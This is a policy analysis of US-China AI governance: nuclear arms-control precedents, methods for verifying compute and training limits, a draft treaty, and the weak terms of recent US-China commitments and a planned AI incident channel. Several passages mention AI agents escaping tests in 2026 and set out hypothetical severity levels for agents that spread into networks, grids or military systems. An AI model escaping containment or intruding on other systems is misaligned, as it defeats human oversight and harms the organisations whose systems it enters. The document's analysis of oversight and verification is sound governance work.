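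Belfield replies that although a trained model may be intangible, training one takes physical resources. If the trend of 2024 continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. The supply of chips is also more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while one to three companies dominate many of the steps in making AI chips.

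The reply is right about training but leaves out what happens afterward. Uranium is used up or stays where it is, but a developer can publish a model that cost a billion dollars to train, and thousands of people can then run it on ordinary rented chips. Distillation also lets other developers avoid repeating part of the original training run. Controlling chips can therefore delay a new level of ability but cannot contain it once a model with that ability is public. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

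An NPT for AI also has a political weakness. The nuclear treaty worked because the two strongest rivals wanted to restrain everybody else, and it didn't limit their own arsenals. A chip agreement could similarly restrain a third country that imports all its chips. But China makes some of its own chips, and the United States already denies it the best ones, so the agreement would have little influence over it. To bring China in, Washington would have to offer chips in exchange for inspections, as the nuclear powers offered reactors. China is also courting developing countries by promising them more access to AI, which would be hard to reconcile with an agreement to ration it.

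An agency could still help establish facts. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports the idea but notes that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran in 2025, and Iran was bombed anyway. Governments decide how to respond to what inspectors find. Such an agency would also take time to create. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that more than a decade passed between the end of the Second World War and the creation of the IAEA.

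Some of the IAEA's verification methods could be applied to AI without an equivalent agency. Krawec (2026) reviews 24 of these methods in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Researchers could quickly build a public database of model releases, chip shipments and company announcements, like the one IAEA analysts use, without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by companies are somewhat harder to get. A complete list of the hardware in every data centre, the closest equivalent to a uranium inventory, would need an authority with the power to demand it.

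### Which precedent for which agreement

| AI agreement | Precedent to start from | What would be different |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about escaped or misused AI | 1963 hotline | A company may know of the accident before its government does |
| Rules for AI agents and military AI in a crisis | Incidents at Sea Agreement | The victim may not know whose AI it was |
| A ceiling on chips or on the size of data centres | 1972 missile limits | Chips are easier to hide than silos, and better algorithms weaken the ceiling |
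| A limit on what large data centres may train | INF Treaty | No instrument yet does for AI what the neutron detector did for missiles |
| Keeping the most dangerous AI from other countries and groups | NPT and IAEA | Nobody can recall a published model |
| A ban on a type of AI research | Biological Weapons Convention | A violation might need even fewer people and less equipment |
| International ownership of frontier AI | Baruch Plan | Companies own the technology, and two powers are close to the front |

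The agreements near the top of the table require the least trust, so they are the easiest place to start, but governments can pursue different kinds at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the rules for warships on 25 May 1972 and the missile limits the next day. Governments likewise don't need to agree on a treaty on training or settle a dispute over chips before setting up a warning system for AI accidents.

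Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missiles until the INF Treaty in 1987. They could wait because missiles were still recognisably the same kind of weapon 24 years later. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found plausible ways to check large-scale training without revealing the model, but engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices. If the United States and China want the option of an INF-style limit within a few years, they need to pay for that work while they are still negotiating a hotline of their own.

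## Checking that a rival keeps its side of an agreement

A government can promise more if it can check that its rival is keeping the same promise. Chinese and Western researchers argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries cooperate. How much access inspectors would need depends on what the agreement limits. Anyone can see that a company has published a model, but finding out whether its AI agents are designing their own successors requires access to its laboratory.

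### What an agreement could limit

| Object of the limit | What an inspector has to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | How many chips each side has, where they are and what they have been running | Better methods produce stronger models below the limit |
| Abilities found in tests | The finished model, with proof that it is the one the developer uses | Tests can miss abilities |
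| Uses, such as cyber operations | The requests a model receives and what it does in response | Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not show this |
| Release | Public websites and products | Developers can still build and use a model in secret |
| Automated AI research | How a laboratory divides its chips, and what its agents work on | AI research looks much like other programming |

Training compute is the most popular thing to monitor, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. But nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for a ban on large training runs, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

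A limit on models' abilities would more directly address what governments fear. However, nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors would discover a dangerous model only once it existed. Testing such a model is also risky, as the escapes of July 2026 showed.

Laboratories could also limit pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each laboratory stop at a given loss until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to continue. To check the loss, an inspector would need the half-finished model and some text that was not in its training data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on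 reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would not cover the abilities a model gains in that stage.

For automated research, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, capabilities research uses 66 per cent of compute normally and 20 per cent during a slowdown, when most of the rest serves customers. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they estimate that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

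Anthropic published figures of this kind about itself in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The outside evaluators it plans to admit could check them, but the Chinese government would probably want its own evaluators.

### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of large AI projects into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

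- the developer made each declared model in the way it claims
- the model has the required properties
- known data centres did no undeclared work
- nobody has hidden data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one

The last task is the hardest. The table compares the methods that inspectors could use for all four.

| Method | What it shows | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
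| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Sales records cover most chips, but factories would have to open their books | The size and location of each country's compute |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | In use now | Few from satellites, more from electricity records |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips there are, how they are connected and whether they are on | Possible now, given access | Layout, security and customers |
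| Security features in chips | What a chip has run, or roughly where it is | Weak versions within months, strong ones within years | The model itself, if the security fails |
| Partial re-running of training | Whether the developer's record of its training is true | Needs research and computers that both sides trust | Code, training data and the model |
| Witnessed model tests | What a declared model can do | Simple versions almost ready | The model and the test questions |
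| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records and secret research | Possible now | Anything the person knows |

A register would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it. Only a few companies make the leading chips and their high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could watch most new production at a small number of sites. American inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip plants.

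Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's list of frontier data centres, which covers only large sites visible in public sources, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

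Satellites can look for hidden sites without anyone's permission, mainly by spotting the cooling equipment that large data centres need. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

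Electricity records can help locate data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, but chemical plants, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. Including smaller sites also makes the search much longer. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin this immediately. They also favour limits on the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but it would be too slow for the updates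 that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

Security features inside chips could reveal more with fewer visits. A chip could keep a protected log of its work, or prove its approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world. If it answers a server within a millisecond, it is less than 150 kilometres from that server, because light travels 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and current chips may not protect such keys well enough against a state. China and the United States would also each have reason to fear hidden functions in the other's chips.

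Separate devices could avoid part of that problem, because both sides could examine them before attaching them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret the recordings, which would not cover clusters they do not know about.

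Re-running tests whether a developer's records are true. The developer saves its model at intervals during training. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved version with the declared code and data, and checks that the result matches the next version. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspector repeats n of them,

chance of picking a false one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

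If 1 per cent of a developer's recorded computations are false and an inspector repeats 300 of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 95 per cent. Chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, so the inspector has to tell harmless differences from false records. The repeat runs would also have to take place on computers that both sides trust, since they expose the developer's code and data.

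The inspector can then subtract the confirmed work from the total that the chips could have done. How small the remainder must be depends on the limit. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each delivering 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 6 per cent of the work they could have done in a month is unexplained. That is about 1.2×10²⁴ operations, which is about 1 per cent of a limit of 10²⁶ but more than a limit of 10²⁴.

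### Testing models and asking people

In a witnessed test, one country's inspectors test another's model without taking it away. The test can run in a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, which hides the model from the inspectors and the test questions from the developer. The inspectors also need proof that the developer gave them the same model it uses. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. Even a secure test can find only the abilities the testers know how to look for.

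People can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a hidden site. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 87 per cent. In practice, these chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal people and punish leaks. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a very large staff who kept it secret for years.

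Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers: security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the violation took place at a hidden site without monitoring devices, the last three layers would have a 78 per cent chance.

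### How soon the methods could work

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip features and attached devices until research advances substantially, but they give no dates. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. Most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They still thought countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access don't need advanced technology. Rivals may not grant that access, since it also exposes their secrets.

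*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that ideal versions of security built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and weaker versions months. It reports little progress since then. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found that most of the methods best suited to a treaty needed research or were speculative. The 2024 estimate covers only the time the work would take once someone funds it.

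### Why a compute limit weakens

The number of chips needed for a training run is

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, the developer needs about 29,000 chips. If training methods then become six times as efficient in a year, training an equally capable model in the same time takes about 4,800 chips.

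| Time | Operations for the same ability | Chips for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7×10²⁵ | 4,800 | 5 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8×10²⁴ | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |

After seven months, the run requires fewer than 10,000 chips, about as many as the smallest site that satellites reliably find. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, reaching that point would take just under a year.

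The sixfold figure may exaggerate how much a small, secret project could do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer with few chips would get only part of the gain.

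In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. A reply noted that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even so, a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the company's 2026 models.

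Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that regulators who relied only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵. That lower threshold would be harder to check in a treaty, because a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days, too few for satellites to find reliably. Inspectors would have to depend on the chip register and on informants.

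Negotiators could schedule yearly reductions in the ceiling on computing power, but they would be guessing at future progress, and each reduction would bring more ordinary developers under inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that regulators will eventually have to add tests of what models can do. The alternative is to slow the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a restriction, from reviews of training code to search warrants. Some are not ready, and Scher thinks some may prove undesirable.

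### A complete draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft of November 2025 combines limits on compute and research with inspections and penalties. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and form its first Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Its members would accept these rules:

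- Training: nobody trains a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or adds more than 10²³ to an existing one. Runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and data.
- Chips: within 120 days, governments bring every group of more than 16 H100 equivalents into monitored data centres. Owners keep their chips. Governments update the register at least every 90 days, and plants stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track them.
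- Use: inspectors check that the chips do only permitted work, such as running existing models. If they cannot be sure, the operator switches the chips off.
- Research: governments ban or supervise work on better training methods for general AI, on training outside monitored sites and on better AI chips. AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease, remains legal.
- Informants: governments protect people who report violations, cancel secrecy contracts that would silence them and offer them asylum.

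Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Under favourable conditions, they could perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The council could order up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in a country each year, and the country would have to open each site within 24 hours.

The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems. Because governments do not yet want such an agreement, Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

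### Objections to the draft

A serious weakness of the inspection rule is that the council must approve each surprise inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. The United States and China would still have their own intelligence, and the draft asks each to run a separate verification effort, but neither could make the other admit inspectors to a suspected building.

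The low ceiling also makes hidden sites harder to rule out. In the earlier example, only about 290 chips are needed to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Scher and colleagues concede that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult. They would rely on sales records, police and informants, which work better when the government running the search wants it to succeed.

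Scher and colleagues focused their draft agreement on training because models in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Agents at the leading laboratories now do much of that research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once such AI existed, governments would also have to control what running models do, which would require more intrusive inspections. Their draft bans much AI research, whether people or agents do it, but an inspector would have to distinguish an agent improving a training method from one fixing a customer's software.

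Even some people who fear superintelligence would object to the research ban, which would restrict publication and teaching and have officials monitor where AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea but think this one is necessary, because a limit on compute would become less and less effective on its own. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. Far more people could work on a new approach with ordinary computers.

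The paper answers the fear of authoritarian government by comparing its draft agreement with the present course, which could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That risk is a good reason to limit superintelligence, but it does not make the proposed powers safe. A government that already watches its scientists could use the rules to watch them more closely, and a promise of asylum helps only those who can leave.

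Under the draft, the United States would also lose its lead, and the medical and economic benefits of stronger AI would be delayed. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction too high. A government that thinks the chance is far lower, or expects safety research to take only a year or two, would have reason to prefer a shorter pause.

### When inspectors find a violation

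Under the draft agreement, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member can sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, without waiting for the council. The attacking member must say publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the government.

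These powers resemble the threat of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but they come with agreed warnings and limits. They also apply to countries that never signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify them as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, but many governments would reject the idea that a country has the right to bomb a data centre for what it might produce later.

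Even accurate inspections can lead to dangerous mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inspected sites break the rules, and inspectors raise an alarm at 90 per cent of those sites and 5 per cent of the others. That produces 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so an attack after every alarm would hit an innocent site about half the time. Giving a rival five days to explain an alarm may not be enough to settle a technical dispute, but a longer delay would give a real violator more time.

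Refusing an inspection can count as evidence too. Baker and colleagues note that governments can presume a violation when a country will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would make refusing riskier, although a country with military secrets at the site might refuse even if it had kept the agreement.

If the United States or China broke an agreement, the most believable penalty would be for the other to resume its own development. This threat deters cheating only if inspectors notice a violation early. For example, a training run that takes 100 days with 29,000 chips would take about 33 days with 87,000. If governments updated a register every 90 days, the shorter run could start and finish between updates, so inspectors would need to monitor the largest sites continuously.

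## Judging what the United States and China have agreed so far

Nothing the United States and China had agreed by early December 2026 would need an inspector or a chip register. They had issued several statements, opened a dialogue and promised to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents. Six questions help to judge how much any such step commits a government to do:

- What does it cover? Almost any behaviour is compatible with a promise about AI in general.
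- What triggers it? A duty to warn means little until both sides know which events set it off.
- Who must act? Officials make the promises but companies run the models, so a promise may need a law or an order behind it.
- What must they do? One meeting is enough to "exchange views", while a duty to send a warning within 24 hours is much harder to meet by accident.
- How does the other side check?
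- What follows a breach? It could be a complaint, a penalty or the end of the agreement.

Even a modest agreement can answer all six questions, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did. Under it, American and Soviet captains knew what to do whenever their ships met, crews could see any breach, and the two navies reviewed complaints every year.

### Three steps under Biden

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at a summit in England. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to study the risks together. The declaration does not require any government to act by a given date or in response to a given event. Later summits also showed how loosely it bound the two powers. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024, and the United States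 did not sign the statement in Paris in 2025.

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists, while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again.

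The agreement on nuclear weapons reached in Lima that November was much more specific. Both governments published a commitment to keep human control over the decision to use them. The United States had already adopted that rule in 2022, so China's acceptance was new. But neither government explained what human control requires. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning of an attack would still make the decision, though perhaps without a real chance to question the warning. Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command to verify compliance, although both have strong reasons of their own to keep the promise.

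### From Beijing to New York

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. They did agree on a general formula for relations, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). By July the plan for AI talks was public. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington.

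The first AI dialogue under Trump took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, as part of trade talks. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established a dialogue and might meet again in two months, but he did not explain how the proposed alert system would work.

The Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence on AI and no mention of alerts. Six days later, China confirmed that it had agreed to an incident channel, so its silence in September probably meant that it had not yet decided or was saving the announcement for the summit.

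### What the two governments announced in Washington

The two governments issued separate texts after the Washington summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, which are similar but not identical. The table compares the two sides' accounts of each step since September.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on 20 September | Dialogue established, alert system proposed | The teams discussed AI |
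| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Military crisis communication | Work will speed up | The two sides will sign a memorandum |
| Human role in military AI, November | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Nothing on military use |

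The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. The difference is harmless as long as the two terms mean the same thing, as they do for Trump. It could matter in a text that sets out duties, because "super intelligence" might cover only the most advanced models, while "AI incidents" might include a driverless taxi crash.

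As announced, the agreement requires the United States and China to create an incident channel but does not require them to use it. Neither side has defined what counts as an incident. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet gives no definition, and Berkowitz found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

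*Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet hours later. That description is still fair, because there were two separate announcements but no signed text.

American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

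The planned memorandum on military crises could matter for AI too, if it covers drones and other uncrewed systems. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) cites China's Foreign Ministry as the source of the promise to sign it. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details. The memorandum would add to 1998 and 2014 agreements on maritime safety, notice of major military activities, and encounters at sea and in the air.

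### The Shenzhen understanding

In a television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent gave two versions of the agreement on military AI. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, they should be involved in major military operations. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second.

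"Involved" is just as vague. It covers both an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list drawn up by AI and one who spends an hour checking the evidence. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that allows some weapons to select targets without a person approving each one. The understanding might therefore not change how American forces operate.

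Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not confirm Bessent's account. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military operations. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI or repeat the commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima.

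The understanding therefore rests on Bessent's word. China may consider it part of "human control", or Bessent may have presented a general exchange of views as an agreement. Beijing's silence in September lasted only six days, so a Chinese text could still appear. But on 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) still found that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Both governments also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons at a summit in Spain in February 2026, which gives reason to doubt that they see the understanding as a firm rule.

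### The November meeting and the December summit

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue met in November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it or missed the date.

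Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. AsiaOne reports that they may settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. No AI agreement is on the published agenda. The United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI would have to come from the two leaders' own meeting.

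### The six questions applied

| Step | What it covers | Trigger | Who must act | What they must do | Check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI risks | None | Governments that signed | Study the risks and cooperate | None | Nothing stated |
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI risks in general | None | Nobody | Nothing after the meeting | Does not apply | Does not apply |
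| Lima, November 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | A decision to use them | Both leaders | Keep the decision in human hands | None | Nothing stated |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Possible AI talks | None | Nobody | Nothing binding | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| New York, September 2026 | AI talks and a proposed alert system | None | Officials | Continue the talks | Whether they meet | Nothing stated |
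| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | AI's risks and benefits | The November date | Officials | Exchange views | Whether they meet | Nothing stated |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Undefined AI incidents | Not defined | Both governments | Set up the channel | Whether it exists | Nothing stated |
| Military memorandum, planned | Crises between armed forces | Not published | Both governments | Sign it | Whether they sign | Not published |
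| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Major military action, on Bessent's account | Launch of an operation | Both armed forces | Involve a human | None | Nothing stated |

The lack of checks matters more for incidents than for nuclear weapons, because a government may well want to hide an accident that embarrasses one of its leading companies or exposes a secret project. The incident channel therefore needs precise duties more than the Lima commitment does.

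### The record of US-China hotlines

On 7 May 1999, about a year after American and Chinese leaders got a direct telephone link, American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week later. The line worked, but Chinese leaders were not ready to speak until they had agreed on a response, and they were reluctant to accept a quick apology while crowds were attacking American diplomatic buildings.

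Later crises went much the same way. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats waited about 12 hours to speak to a senior official. The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up their own direct phone line, but when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had also suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until late 2023.

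China has treated contact partly as something to withdraw when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want it. An AI channel could avoid some of this problem if technicians ran it and kept it separate from diplomatic protests. This separation would be easier after an AI agent escaped than after an embassy bombing, because the technicians could exchange useful facts without either government admitting fault.

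### What a working incident channel needs

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gave Lim and Kok three requirements: named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. The contacts would have to be on duty day and night and have the authority to confirm receipt and pass on technical facts without waiting for their leaders. Written messages would reduce translation errors and leave a record. Regular tests would show whether anyone answers.

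Severity levels would keep minor failures from burying urgent ones, and deadlines would tell each side when to expect news. Neither government has published a scale, but one could look like this invented example:

| Level | Example | First message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent escapes a test but stays inside the developer's network | Monthly summary |
| 2 | An agent breaks into a foreign company's computers | Within 24 hours |
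| 3 | An agent is spreading, or has entered a power grid, bank or hospital | Within one hour |
| 4 | An agent has entered military or nuclear systems | At once, to the leaders' offices as well |

The July intrusion at Hugging Face would have counted as level 2 if the victim had been Chinese. A 24-hour deadline might not have shortened the week of uncertainty that followed, because the 24 hours can start only when a developer suspects its own model.

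Developers are usually the first to know about an accident, so the lack of a role for companies is a serious gap. National rules would fill it unevenly. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, China sorts cybersecurity incidents into four levels and gives most network operators four hours to report the more serious ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that sets a reporting deadline. The US government might therefore learn about an accident too late to warn China within a day.

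Companies also have reasons to stay silent. A developer that reports a break-in at a Chinese bank may be admitting to a crime and exposing itself to lawsuits. Governments could promise that a prompt report will not itself be used as evidence against the company, while keeping the company liable for the damage. They would also have to decide which details a developer may leave out of the report, such as the model's design.

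A dishonest government could report a deliberate attack as an accident. Technical details that the victim can check would make this harder, and so would a duty to help shut the agent down.

Silence is dangerous too, especially if the channel normally works. Suppose China traces an intrusion to an American AI and initially estimates an 80 per cent chance that it was an accident and a 20 per cent chance that it was an attack. If Washington promptly reports 30 per cent of accidents and never reports an attack, silence raises China's estimate of an attack only to 26 per cent. If Washington reports 90 per cent of accidents, silence raises the estimate to 71 per cent. One missed message could then cause more alarm than having no channel. Officials should therefore send a first message even if they can say only that they are investigating.

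### The United Nations

China has long wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies:

- Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year on the evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects.
- Global Dialogue on AI Governance: a meeting of governments, companies and other groups, with the first sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

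Neither deals with military AI or can give orders to a government. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still has two American members and two Chinese ones. It could help the SI Dialogue by giving both sides a common account of the evidence, such as how often agents escape their tests, but Washington would have to be willing to use that account. Kratsios rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control" for AI.

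Military AI is being negotiated separately. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any large military power can block the result.

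China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once started and that can change their own behaviour in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and keep almost everything it is developing. The negotiators in Geneva will have to define human involvement, which Trump and Xi have not done. If the Shenzhen understanding is real, American and Chinese delegates should be able to propose common wording.

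### Foundation or symbolism

People who see these steps as a foundation mostly value the regular meetings. George Chen called the September talks a success because both sides had committed to continue, and he expected substantive progress to follow once they trusted each other. Sun thinks the alert system can work before they trust each other, since the two governments need only recognise that they share some weaknesses. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level and military contacts could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That would be an improvement, because Trump and Xi have announced nearly all of this year's progress themselves.

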